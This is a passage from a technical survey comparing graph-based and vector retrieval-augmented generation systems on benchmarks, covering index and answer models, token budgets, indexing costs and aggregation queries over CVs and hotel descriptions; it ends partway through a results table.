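Han and colleagues also changed the index model on summarization questions, which are closer to synthesis. On ODSum-story, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the index model raised GraphRAG's ROUGE-2 recall from 7.19 to 7.45. Vector RAG scored 8.44, so the change closed about a fifth of the gap.

In a second table, building the index with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini raised GraphRAG's recall only from 10.31 to 10.84, still well below vector RAG's 14.24. The caption lists the 8B model and ODSum-meeting, but the scores for vector RAG and for GraphRAG with the GPT-4o mini index don't match the paper's main results for that combination. They almost exactly match another table's scores for the 70B model on SQuALITY, and a third table gives the same scores for the 70B model on ODSum-meeting. The answer model was therefore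 probably the 70B one, but the dataset is uncertain.

Changing the answer model had a larger effect. The next table gives ROUGE-2 F1 with GPT-4o mini as GraphRAG's index model throughout.

| System | SQuALITY, 8B → 70B answer model | QMSum, 8B → 70B answer model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 10.1 → 11.0 | 6.3 → 9.5 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 10.1 → 9.6 | 5.6 → 9.1 |
| GraphRAG, "global" search | 7.0 → 5.6 | 3.2 → 6.0 |

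On QMSum, every system gained about 3 points from the larger answer model, while the better index model added less than 0.2 points of F1 in either test. On SQuALITY, the larger model helped vector RAG but lowered both GraphRAG scores.

The QMSum gains may partly reflect answer length. With the 70B model, vector RAG's precision and recall were nearly equal (10.4 and 10.0), so its answers were probably about as long as the human summaries. With the 8B model, the wide gap between precision and recall noted earlier indicates a large mismatch in length. A model could raise F1 by writing answers closer in length to the human summaries, without finding more key points in the same text.

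### Index models with 3 to 14 billion parameters

Komarov and colleagues tested their system, RAGU, on the medical questions from GraphRAG-Bench, changing only the index model. GPT-4o mini (2024) wrote every answer. The Qwen2.5 index models date from 2024, and Meno-Lite is the researchers' own 2026 model, derived from Qwen2.5.

| Index model | Examples in the extraction prompt | Accuracy, summary questions | Accuracy, creative tasks |
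|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | no | 63.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | no | 64.1% | 58.2% |
| Meno-Lite, 7B | no | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | yes | 65.6% | 59.1% |

The size of the index model reportedly shifts accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but the summary scores span 1.8 points. Either difference is small, though the 14B model had the advantage of examples in its prompt.

Coverage barely changed either. When Meno-Lite replaced the 7B Qwen2.5 model, RAGU's coverage fell from 73.2% to 71.1% on summary questions and rose from 56.4% to 57.4% on creative tasks. Coverage for HippoRAG 2 and LightRAG changed by at most 1.5 points. Yet on a separate test of relation extraction, Meno-Lite had an F1 of 0.347 and the Qwen2.5 model only 0.192. That test used Russian text, so Meno-Lite's advantage may be smaller on English medical guidelines.

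HippoRAG 2 and RAGU may be less sensitive to the index model because both can give the answer model original passages. In experiments by Nishida and colleagues, where the answer model saw only community reports, the quality of the triples mattered much more. Komarov and colleagues suggest that RAGU is less sensitive because it merges duplicates and summarises their descriptions. This seems less likely, because LightRAG was just as insensitive even though they describe it as lacking this step.

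These results don't necessarily conflict with the 3.9-point gain on MultiHop-RAG. That gain came from indexing with GPT-4o, whereas the largest index model in the medical test had 14 billion parameters. The gain also required a 70-billion-parameter answer model, but GPT-4o mini wrote all the medical answers. The type of question may matter too. However, when Meno-Lite replaced the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss (2025) as the index model, RAGU's accuracy changed by at most 2.9 points on three factual question sets, two of them multi-hop.

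The argument for building the index with a small model is that extracting facts from a text takes language skill, which grows more slowly with model size than world knowledge does. When Komarov and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose 21-fold on a general-knowledge quiz but only fourfold on questions that came with all the facts needed to answer them.

A fourfold rise is still large, and neither task tests extraction. On the researchers' own extraction benchmark, the combined score rose from 0.356 with the 7B Qwen2.5 model to 0.416 with the 32B one. The researchers also warn that weak index models add errors that RAGU's later steps can't fully remove. The medical results support choosing a 7B index model over a 14B one, but they don't show that a much stronger model wouldn't help.

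### What models can answer without retrieval

Zhou and colleagues asked four models from 2024 the same questions with and without retrieved text, to see how much retrieval adds to what a model learned in training. The first table shows accuracy on MultiHop-RAG, which they call MultihopQA.

| Model | No retrieval | Vector RAG | HippoRAG | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 49.0% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 56.1% |
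| Qwen2.5, 32B | 45.1% | 56.3% | 48.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.5% | 59.3% | 67.7% | 60.6% |

With GPT-4o mini, vector RAG did no better than no retrieval. This suggests that the model already knew much of the material, though scores on this question set overstate what models know. A model that knew nothing about the news articles could score about 40%. Comparison and ordering questions make up 56% of the set, and guessing would get about half of them right. Another 12% are unanswerable, so a model without documents could get them right by saying that it lacked the information.

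ALCE's answers are harder to guess because they are full sentences. Zhou and colleagues class both datasets as requiring some synthesis, but ALCE's score is closer to a measure of coverage because it is the share of expected strings that appear in an answer.

| Model | No retrieval | Vector RAG | HippoRAG | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 15.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 30.5% | 39.5% | 37.4% | 39.3% |
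| Llama 3, 70B | 31.2% | 35.0% | 32.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.0% | 35.7% | 39.3% | 29.8% |

Vector RAG added 14 points for the 8B Llama model but less than 1 point for GPT-4o mini, which suggests that GPT-4o mini already knew much of the material. Retrieval may still have supplied some strings it didn't know and led it to omit others that it knew. On a private archive, where the model can't know the answers, retrieval should help much more.

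The ranking of the systems also depends on the model. On MultihopQA, RAPTOR led with three of the four models, but with the fourth, GPT-4o mini, HippoRAG led by 7 points. On ALCE, RAPTOR was the best of the three systems with Llama 3 8B, but with GPT-4o mini it scored 5 points lower than the model did without retrieval.

For HippoRAG and RAPTOR, these tables don't isolate the effect of the answer model. Zhou and colleagues attribute HippoRAG's gain with GPT-4o mini to a better graph and more accurate extraction of names from the questions, so the model used for those steps seems to have changed too. Only the columns for no retrieval and vector RAG, which need no language model to build an index, show the effect of the answer model alone.

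They also varied the language model on broad questions about the MultihopSum collection, which fully qualify as synthesis questions. They report that the other published methods still did worse than GraphRAG's global search. These results measure a judge's overall preferences rather than coverage of key points.

### A better answer model or a more detailed graph?

A team with a limited budget could spend it on a more detailed graph or a better answer model. *How Much Structure Should Agentic Graph Memory Build for Text Retrieval?* (Kashyap, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026), an IBM workshop paper, compares the two on multi-hop questions.

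Their lighter graph contains entities, simple relations and links to the source passages, and they improved its extraction prompt with an automatic method. The more detailed graph also matches entities and relations to Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and adds qualifiers to the relations. Both use the same kind of search as HippoRAG 2. Llama 4 Maverick (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) answered the questions. The table gives their F1 scores on 1,000 questions from each dataset.

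| Dataset | Lighter graph, Maverick → Sonnet | More detailed graph, Maverick → Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 52.8 → 59.7 | 52.1 → 58.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 78.5 → 79.8 | 81.3 → 83.0 |
| HotpotQA | 76.9 → 79.7 | 78.3 → 81.7 |

A better answer model raised scores more than a more detailed graph did on two of the three datasets. On MuSiQue, the better answer model added nearly 7 points, while the more detailed graph lowered the score by about 1. On HotpotQA, both helped, but the answer model helped more. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the graph added about 3 points and the answer model added 1 to 2. The more detailed graph also took 10 to 16 times as many tokens to build.

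The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Only the answer model was supposed to change, but when Sonnet replaced Maverick on the lighter graph, the share of needed passages in the top five results on MuSiQue rose from 66.5% to 69.0%. HippoRAG 2's search uses a language model to filter triples, so Sonnet may have replaced Maverick in that step too. Kashyap and colleagues did not run significance tests, and they caution against reading much into gaps of about one point. They also note that their search relies mainly on links between entities and passages, so it may not use all the information in a detailed graph.

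Their main comparison is harder to interpret. The lighter graph scored 52.8 on MuSiQue, and a graph with events and abstract concepts scored 43.3. But Maverick answered from the lighter graph and Llama 3.3 70B (2024) from the other, and only the lighter graph had the improved prompt. A smaller but fairer test, on 250 questions, used the same language models for both graphs and no improved prompt. The lighter graph scored 49.9 and the other 44.6, so the extra detail still seems to have lowered the score.

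The index model again made little difference. Kashyap and colleagues built the Wikidata-based graph for MuSiQue with three index models and used Maverick to answer the questions from each version. F1 was 52.1 with Granite 4.1 30B, 51.4 with Llama 3.3 70B and 50.9 with gpt-oss 20B.

Retrieval mattered far more for Llama 3.3 70B on MuSiQue than for GPT-4o mini on MultihopQA. On the 250 MuSiQue questions, Llama had an F1 of 25.4 without retrieved text, about half its score with the lighter graph.

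### Synthesis questions and 2026 models

The MuSiQue results are only weak evidence of how a 2026 model would handle answers that need many facts. With the lighter graph, replacing Maverick with Sonnet 4.6 raised F1 by 6.4 points on questions that link two facts, 9.8 on those that link three and 2.8 on those that link four. The last group has only 166 questions, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. Missing evidence could also explain it.

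None of these four studies used a 2026 model to write answers to synthesis questions. Only Komarov and colleagues scored answers against lists of key points, and their answer model was GPT-4o mini. The TREC 2026 results described earlier include coverage scores for systems with 2026 models, but those systems did not use GraphRAG, RAPTOR or HippoRAG. The four studies also did not test whether a leading 2026 model, used as the index model, would write community summaries that keep more of the points a corpus mentions only once.

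## How much do the results depend on the retrieval budget?

The amount of text a system reads can matter as much as the model that reads it. On MultiHop-RAG, a better index model raised GraphRAG's accuracy by at most 3.9 points. When Han and colleagues gave vector RAG as much text as GraphRAG received, vector RAG gained 5.2 points and nearly matched GraphRAG. Many of the comparisons described so far did not equalise the amount of text, so some of the gains credited to a graph or a tree may come from reading more text.

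A system can use language-model tokens at three points:

- **Index cost** is what the index model reads and writes before anyone asks a question. Vector RAG has none, because it needs only an embedding model.
- **Search cost** is what a language model reads for one question before the final prompt. In global search this is the map step, and in HippoRAG 2 it is the filtering of triples. Plain vector RAG and RAPTOR have none.
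- **Context budget** is the retrieved text in the final prompt.

Two systems can have the same context budget and still differ enormously in the other two costs.

### One window against ninety-three

Edge and colleagues used 8,000-token windows for all six of their methods, but the methods did not all use the same amount of text. Vector RAG gave the model only one window of text. Global search first gave the answer model every community summary at the chosen level, using as many windows as needed, and then generated its final answer from one window.

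| Method | Podcasts: tokens read | In 8,000-token windows | News: tokens read | In 8,000-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | up to 8,000 | 1 | up to 8,000 | 1 |
| Global search, root summaries | 26,657 | 3 | 39,770 | 5 |
| Global search, second level | 225,756 | 28 | 352,641 | 44 |
| Global search, third level | 565,720 | 71 | 980,898 | 123 |
| Global search, lowest level | 746,100 | 93 | 1,140,266 | 143 |
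| Direct summarisation | 1,014,611 | 127 | 1,707,694 | 213 |

On the podcasts, the lowest-level summaries required 28 times as much reading as the root summaries but raised the win rate over vector RAG only from 72% to 79%. The root summaries provided most of the advantage with three times vector RAG's reading. An obvious control would be to have vector RAG retrieve about 27,000 tokens of chunks and process them with the same map-reduce steps. The 2024 experiments did not include this control, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the summaries and how much from the extra context windows.

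Edge and colleagues tested whether a bigger context window would help vector RAG. They tried 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo, which accepts 128,000. To their surprise, answers from the smallest window did best on comprehensiveness, with an average win rate of 58.1% in the judge's comparisons. The smallest window's win rates on diversity and empowerment were close to even (52.4% and 51.3%). The researchers therefore used 8,000 tokens for every method.

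On this evidence, the 8,000-token limit did not handicap vector RAG, at least within a single prompt. But the test put all the extra text into one prompt, where a model can overlook text in the middle. Global search avoids that problem by splitting the text across many prompts, which the test did not try with vector RAG. The test also relied on a judge's preferences and on a model that is now old. A 2026 model might well make better use of 64,000 tokens.

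### Prompt sizes in GraphRAG-Bench

Xiang and colleagues kept each system's default retrieval settings, and the prompts differed greatly in length. The table shows each system's average prompt size and its context relevance, a score for how much of the retrieved text is relevant to the question. The relevance scores are for summary questions, and vector RAG's are for the version with a reranker.

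| System | Tokens, novels | Tokens, medical | Relevance, novels | Relevance, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 879 | 954 | 83% | 91% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 | 1,020 | 88% | 87% |
| RAPTOR | 3,441 | 3,510 | 63% | 59% |
| HippoRAG | 7,208 | 7,342 | 59% | 49% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 38,707 | 39,821 | 43% | 5% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 331,375 | 332,881 | 15% | 12% |

HippoRAG's prompts were eight times as long as vector RAG's, so its graph may not explain its higher evidence recall on the novels.

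HippoRAG 2 allows a fairer comparison, because its prompts were only 7% to 15% longer than vector RAG's. On summary questions, it retrieved 9 points more of the evidence than vector RAG for the novels and 8 points less for the medical text.

The low relevance of the text that global search retrieved may also help explain why its answers used so little of it. On the medical creative tasks, where its coverage was only 14%, its relevance score was under 3%, so almost everything the model read was irrelevant.

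The paper's text and tables give different lengths for the longest prompts. In the text, global search prompts grow from 7,800 to as many as 40,000 tokens as the tasks get harder, and LightRAG prompts are about 10,000 tokens. The tables give averages of about 331,000 for global search and 101,000 for LightRAG. An average can't exceed a maximum, so either one set of figures is wrong or the two count different things, such as a single prompt and all the prompts for a question.

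The text's figure for LightRAG looks more credible than the table's, because the paper's settings limit LightRAG's context to three parts of 4,000 tokens each. The table's figure for global search is about six times the length of a 56,000-token book, which would be odd if each search covered one book, as the scores suggest. Even by the lower figures, global search used 9 to 45 times as many tokens as vector RAG.

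### The same number of tokens on MultiHop-RAG

Han and colleagues had each system retrieve its ten best items. Vector RAG retrieved ten chunks, while GraphRAG's local search retrieved ten entities along with their descriptions, relationships and community summaries. On MultiHop-RAG, this came to 3,631 tokens for vector RAG and 9,770 for GraphRAG.

The researchers then increased the number of chunks until vector RAG's input was about as long as GraphRAG's. GPT-4o mini built the graph, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of questions.

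| Question type | Vector RAG, ten chunks | Vector RAG, matched length | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG's lead at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify something from several reports | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | −32 questions |
| Compare reports | 56.3% | 59.6% | 60.2% | +5 |
| Put events in order | 25.7% | 43.7% | 49.1% | +31 |
| Unanswerable from the corpus | 91.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 0 |
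| All 2,556 questions | 65.8% | 71.0% | 71.2% | +4 |

GraphRAG's overall lead shrank from 5.4 points to 0.16, or four questions. Matching the length closed 97% of the gap.

Han and colleagues write that their main conclusions still stand and that the differences between the systems "cannot be explained solely by retrieved input length". That is true for individual question types, where GraphRAG still leads by 5 points on the order of events and trails by 4 on identification. But input length explains nearly all of the difference in overall accuracy, and the two systems end up with the same average. Their different strengths could matter to a user who mostly asks one kind of question.

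GraphRAG's remaining lead on questions about the order of events also needs some caution, because 49% is about what guessing would give. Longer input raised vector RAG's score on these questions by 18 points but lowered its score on unanswerable questions by almost 3, which suggests that some of the gain came from attempting an answer more often. Both systems now score the same on unanswerable questions, so more frequent guessing does not obviously explain GraphRAG's lead, but neither system shows much skill at ordering events.

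With GPT-4o as the index model, GraphRAG scored 75.1%, 4 points above the length-matched vector RAG. A better graph may therefore give GraphRAG an advantage at equal length. However, Han and colleagues matched the length only against the GPT-4o mini graph, and a more detailed graph could also supply more text.

Extra text had much less effect on summarisation, which is closer to synthesis. On ODSum-story, GraphRAG's input was 4.5 times as long as vector RAG's (10,244 tokens against 2,279). The matched test, which the paper labels ODSum-meeting, gave these results with the 70-billion-parameter answer model.

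| System | ROUGE-2 precision | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG, ten chunks | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.1 |
| Vector RAG, matched length | 12.8 | 14.1 | 11.3 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 12.5 | 10.3 | 9.6 |

A larger context budget does not guarantee better coverage. Vector RAG's recall did not rise when it got more chunks, and GraphRAG's was nearly 4 points lower despite the long input. The first ten chunks may already have held most of what the human summaries mention. The answer model may instead have left out the additional material, which would fit the large losses after retrieval in other synthesis tests.

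### Equal context, unequal search

Han and colleagues report how many tokens each stage used in two further tests. LongBench-v2 tests reasoning over long texts, and LoCoMo asks about long conversations over many sessions. HippoRAG 2 and vector RAG used almost the same number of tokens to generate answers, so these tests compare them at nearly equal context budgets.

| Measure | Vector RAG | RAPTOR | HippoRAG 2 |
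|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 score, one document | 37.5 | 41.2 | 33.8 |
| LongBench-v2 score, several documents | 35.1 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| LoCoMo score, several sessions | 33.6 | 31.7 | 36.1 |
| LoCoMo score, overall | 51.1 | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| LoCoMo tokens, search | 0 | 0 | 11.30 million |
| LoCoMo tokens, answering | 4.72 million | 3.65 million | 4.72 million |

HippoRAG 2 did better than vector RAG by 5.2 points when the evidence was spread across several documents and by 2.5 points when it was spread across several sessions, but it did worse on single documents. The gains are the best support here for the idea that a graph helps gather scattered evidence even when it adds no text to the final prompt.

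On LoCoMo, HippoRAG 2 used more than twice as many tokens to search as to answer, presumably because a language model filters the triples for every question. In total, it used 3.4 times as many tokens per question as vector RAG. The researchers did not try using those extra tokens to give vector RAG a longer prompt or to have a language model filter its chunks.

RAPTOR answered from less text than the other two because its summaries are usually shorter than the chunks. On LoCoMo it used 23% fewer tokens for answering than vector RAG and scored about a point lower overall, which may be partly due to the smaller budget.

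### A limit of about 2,000 tokens

*LiteRAG* (Coll Tejeda, García López and Barcelona-Pons, 2026) held a range of systems to the same low budget of about 2,000 tokens of context. The paper's own system, also called LiteRAG, uses GraphRAG's index but selects relationships by a fixed scoring rule and writes them out as short statements. The test used 160 questions written by experts and a corpus of 1,280 documents on distributed computing, about 500,000 tokens in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small 2025 model, wrote the answers.

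| System | Tokens per question, default | Score, default | Score, about 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 4,599 | 77.5 | 72.3 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 7,866 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 643,909 | 71.4 | – |
| GraphRAG, DRIFT search | 6,441,013 | 65.7 | 52.4 |
| LiteRAG | 2,291 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

At its default settings, local search used 71% more tokens than vector RAG and scored slightly lower. Under the token limit, it scored one point higher. Entity descriptions may work slightly better than chunks when space is limited, but a one-point difference on 160 questions is weak evidence.

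Global search has no score under the limit because its map-reduce procedure reads every summary at the chosen level, so its token use cannot be capped in the same way. A smaller window would only spread the same summaries over more calls, and skipping summaries would make it a different, selective search. DRIFT, a GraphRAG mode that starts from community summaries and then pursues follow-up questions, also exceeded the limit, using 570,440 tokens per question even at its most restricted setting.

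The test favours LiteRAG in some respects. The limit is close to LiteRAG's default, so only the other systems needed different settings. The score gives 60% of its weight to a language-model judge, 25% to similarity of meaning and 15% to ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. More than three-quarters of LiteRAG's lead over vector RAG at default settings comes from ROUGE-L, while the judge rated the two almost equally (0.909 and 0.904). The average also mixes broad thematic questions with requests for literal citations, and it doesn't measure how many key points an answer covers.

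In the same experiments, Coll Tejeda and colleagues increased the corpus from 40 documents to 1,280. Vector RAG's use stayed near 4,500 tokens per question, while global search's rose from 26,633 to 643,909. Vector RAG's score fell by 3 points and global search's barely changed, but vector RAG was still 6 points ahead at 1,280 documents. At that size, global search took 163 seconds and cost 6.8 cents per question, while vector RAG took 2 seconds and cost 0.06 cents.

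### What an index costs to build

Xiang and colleagues measured the language-model tokens needed to index one novel of about 56,000 tokens. Han and colleagues give totals for LongBench-v2 and LoCoMo, which are roughly 32.3 million and 218,400 tokens long, judging by the number of tokens vector RAG embedded. The figures in brackets are tokens used per token of source text.

| System | One novel | LongBench-v2 | LoCoMo |
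|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 115,541 (2.1) | 50.2 million (1.6) | 287,700 (1.3) |
| HippoRAG | 177,961 (3.2) | – | – |
| HippoRAG 2 | 329,993 (5.9) | 184.5 million (5.7) | 1.18 million (5.4) |
| GraphRAG | 654,673 (11.7) | – | – |

HippoRAG 2 uses five to six tokens per source token on each of three very different collections. RAPTOR uses one to two. GraphRAG needed twice as many tokens as HippoRAG 2 on the novel, but more than 12 times as many input tokens on the MuSiQue corpus. MuSiQue consists of many short passages, and repeating long instructions for each one may explain part of that difference.

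Token totals also don't show that output tokens cost more than input tokens, because a model reads its input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. *TERAG* (Xiao, Tsang and Bai, 2025) therefore focuses on reducing output. Its system extracts only names and broad concepts from each passage and links those that occur together. It indexed MuSiQue with 2.4 million input tokens and 0.7 million output tokens, while LightRAG used 68.5 million and 18.3 million.

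TERAG's saving came with less accurate answers than GraphRAG's. Its F1 on MuSiQue was 29.6, compared with 38.5 for GraphRAG and 29.3 for LightRAG, and the answer model scored 26.1 with no retrieval. For very large collections, a cheap index may still be the only affordable one. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate of $33,000 for indexing 5 gigabytes of legal documents with a graph-based method.

### When does a GraphRAG index pay for itself?

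An index costs a lot once and can then make each broad question cheaper. The alternative for such questions is direct summarisation, which rereads the whole corpus every time. The number of questions at which the two cost the same is:

break-even = index cost / (tokens read per question without the index − tokens read per question with it)

For the podcasts, direct summarisation requires reading 1,014,611 tokens per question, while global search over the root summaries requires 26,657, a saving of 987,954. Edge and colleagues report that building the index took 281 minutes, but they give no token total. If building it used 3 million tokens, global search would use fewer tokens overall from the fourth question onward.

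Three million tokens is probably too low. Xiang and colleagues measured 11.7 indexing tokens per source token on the novel. At that rate, building the podcast index would use about 11.9 million tokens, and the break-even point would be about 12 questions. The rate may not apply exactly, since the two studies used different chunk sizes and models.

| Summaries used | Saving per question | Break-even, 3 million tokens | Break-even, 11.9 million tokens |
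|---|---|---|---|
| Root level | 987,954 | 4 questions | about 12 |
| Lowest level | 268,511 | 12 questions | about 44 |

The index takes more questions to pay for itself when measured in money rather than tokens, because 18% of the tokens used to index the novel were output tokens, which cost more. At the prices Coll Tejeda and colleagues used, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, the larger podcast index would cost about $1.83. Each root-level question would save 9.9 cents of input, so the index would pay for itself at the nineteenth question. The true figure is somewhat lower, because this calculation leaves out the cost of writing partial answers, which direct summarisation needs for at least 127 batches and root-level search for only four.

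The saving depends on the summaries being much shorter than the corpus. On the distributed-computing papers, global search used about 644,000 tokens per question for a corpus of about 500,000. Part of that total is instructions and partial answers, which direct summarisation would need too, but at those settings the index may never have saved as many tokens as it took to build. Rebuilding the index when documents change would use more tokens, which savings on later questions would have to offset.

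GraphRAG's index never saves tokens overall compared with vector RAG. Vector RAG needs no language model to build its index and read at most 8,000 tokens per question on the podcasts, while even GraphRAG's root-level search uses at least 18,657 more. The reason to choose GraphRAG over vector RAG would be better answers, and on broad questions the evidence for those is still mostly a judge's preference.

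## Which changes recover missed points, and what if the answer needs every matching item?

When a question needs every matching item, the best results so far come from turning the documents into a table or having a program filter the whole collection. In a test on 350 hotel descriptions, a filtering system scored 62%, while HippoRAG 2 scored 20% and GraphRAG 1%. For open-ended synthesis, retrieving more of the evidence has often improved the answer only slightly, and having the model write a second draft from the same passages has helped more.

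### Two tests of aggregation

If 40 CVs meet a condition and a system finds 38 of them, a summary of the candidates loses very little, but the count is wrong.

*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* introduces GlobalQA, a set of more than 13,000 questions about some 2,000 real CVs. To answer them, a system must count matching CVs, find the highest or lowest value, sort candidates, or list the top k. About 43% of the questions need more than 20 CVs, and none needs more than 50. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 with Qwen2.5 14B as the answer model.

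| System | Top k | Counting | Sorting | Extremes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| FLARE | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| HyperGraphRAG | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GlobalRAG | 7.9 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

FLARE searches again whenever the model assigns low probability to the text it is generating. HyperGraphRAG, whose links can join more than two entities, is the only graph-based system for which the paper reports scores. The paper lists HippoRAG 2 among its baselines but gives no results for it, and it does not test GraphRAG or RAPTOR.

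Each search returned 20 documents, so a single search could supply at most half of the evidence for a question about 40 CVs. GlobalRAG, the paper's own system, can search up to ten times. It retrieves whole CVs, uses a small language model to discard irrelevant ones, and counts and sorts with ordinary code. In a separate test, its score fell from 7.3 to 1.5 without the filter and the code, and to 0.4 when it retrieved 512-token chunks instead of whole CVs. A chunk that gives someone's years of experience may not include their name.

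All these systems do badly on the test, but it is a poor guide to which one counts best. GlobalRAG has a tool for counting and still scored zero. FLARE scored highest even though it retrieved almost none of the needed CVs, so its correct counts were presumably guesses. A language model also helped decide which CVs belong to each reference answer, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements over a vague condition.

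*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller test called AGGBench, with 362 queries over 45 research papers about graph-based RAG. An example query is how many datasets researchers use for multi-hop question answering. A language model labelled each pair of query and chunk, then people checked the likely matches and changed about 10% of the labels. Just over half of the queries have five or fewer matching items, and the longest list has 29.

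The core version contains only the 45 papers. The full version drops some queries and adds unrelated documents, so that only about 1% of the chunks contain evidence. Alongside evidence recall, the researchers measure:

relative count error = |reported count − true count| / true count

| System | Full: evidence recall | Full: count error | Core: evidence recall | Core: count error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
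| No retrieval | 0% | 1.77 | 0% | 1.08 |
| Vector RAG | 0.8% | 0.53 | 4.2% | 0.46 |
| LightRAG | 3.1% | 1.31 | 9.6% | 0.90 |
| HippoRAG | 9.2% | 0.46 | 4.1% | 0.50 |
| DFA | 21.1% | 0.86 | 62.3% | 0.54 |

On the full version, HippoRAG had the lowest average count error of all the systems tested, even though it retrieved only 9% of the evidence. A system can get a low error without finding much. If the true counts for three queries are 2, 4 and 10, a program that always answers "3" has errors of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.70, and its average of 0.48 is about as good as HippoRAG's. Recall is a more useful measure for anyone who needs the items themselves.

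DFA is the researchers' own system. It resolves ambiguities in the query, filters the chunks in several rounds, and has a language model check what is left. It keeps the discarded chunks in case a filter was too strict. All the scores in the table are with GPT-4o mini. With Gemini 3 Flash, DFA's recall on the full version rose from 21% to 49%, so the choice of model matters a lot, but the system still missed about half of the evidence.

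Zhu and colleagues examined HippoRAG's failure on one query about how many papers apply to the legal domain. They blame a predefined schema that lacks the concept. But HippoRAG extracts free-form triples without a predefined schema, so it more likely failed because some of the papers mention contracts or courts but produced no node resembling "legal domain". The study did not include GraphRAG or RAPTOR, so neither aggregation test has a score for a tree-based system.

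### Turning the documents into a table

If all the documents describe the same kind of thing, an index model can extract the same facts from each one. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, call their version of this S-RAG. It has three steps:

1. **Infer a schema.** A language model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes a list of attributes. Each has a name, a type, a description and example values. The model revises the list over four rounds.
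2. **Fill a table.** The model reads every document and writes one row for it. A program checks that each value has the right type.
3. **Query the table.** When a question arrives, a model translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The database computes the result, and a model puts it into words.

Five CVs might produce this table:

| Candidate | Country | Years of experience |
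|---|---|---|
| Amara | Kenya | 4 |
| Ben | US | 9 |
| Chiara | Italy | 1.5 |
| Dev | India | 6 |
| Elif | Turkey | 3 |

Someone asks how many candidates outside the US have more than two years of experience. The query counts the rows where the country is not "US" and the experience is greater than 2. Amara, Dev and Elif match, so the answer is 3. The query would work the same way with 5,000 CVs, and no context budget would limit how many rows it could count.

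An error in a single cell can make the count wrong. If Chiara's CV says "18 months" and the model enters 18, the answer becomes 4. It also becomes 4 if the model enters "USA" for Ben, because the query then treats him as living abroad. If the model leaves Dev's experience blank, the database skips him and returns 2. S-RAG tries to prevent such errors by giving the model the same descriptions and examples for every document. It also gives the query-writing model the values that occur in each column, so that model can detect that "US" and "USA" both appear.

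Koshorek and colleagues tested S-RAG with an inferred schema and with one written by hand. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

| Documents | Vector RAG | S-RAG, inferred schema | S-RAG, hand-written schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 hotel descriptions | 33% | 52% | 90% |
| 22 World Cup articles | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Company filings, aggregation questions only | 60% | 23% | 73% |

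The hand-written schema made a large difference. It took only a few hours to write, but it includes every attribute that the test questions need. A team that doesn't know its users' questions in advance couldn't count on its schema being that complete. The hotel test also suits S-RAG unusually well, because the researchers generated the descriptions from a table. The World Cup scores are weaker evidence about retrieval, since OpenAI's o3 scored 71% on those questions without any documents.

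On company filings, the inferred schema did much worse than vector RAG. The schema described one attribute only as a company's capital expenditure, with no unit, so the table recorded both a million and a billion as 1. Filling the table is also expensive for long documents. A language model would have to read all 360 filings, which contain about 39 million tokens.

Some collections have no suitable schema. The tram archive's council minutes, press reports and engineering papers share few attributes beyond a date and a title, and a document may give no reason for abandoning the tram, or several. S-RAG also leaves out lists and nested attributes, so it can't easily record several employers from one CV. Nor does its table have columns for attributes that nobody anticipated. For such cases, Koshorek and colleagues suggest using the table to narrow down the documents, then running vector RAG on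 the rest. With a hand-written schema, this scored 70% on the full set of questions about company filings, compared with 68% for vector RAG alone.

They did not compare S-RAG with GraphRAG, RAPTOR or HippoRAG, and their aggregation tests don't cover open-ended synthesis.

### Filtering the collection for each question

A system can also extract information only after it receives the question. *Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026), from the data-management company Cohesity, describes an agent that does this. The agent is a language model that chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It writes text patterns, and a program applies them to every document in a set and saves the matching documents as a new, named set. Later steps can intersect or subtract sets, extract a value from each document, and count or average the values.

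For the CVs, the agent might save everyone outside the US as a set and then extract the number before the word "years". The program would report that it found a value in only three of the four CVs, since Chiara's says "18 months". It also shows excerpts from the CVs that matched each filter and from those that didn't. The agent can then write a second pattern for months. Vector RAG gives no comparable warning, because a top-k search does not report what it left out.

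Hasson and colleagues ran their system, ScalableRAG, on two versions of the hotel test, with GPT-4.1 as the answer model throughout. A judge could give partial credit.

| System | 50 hotels | 350 hotels |
|---|---|---|
| ScalableRAG, with a light index | 73% | 62% |
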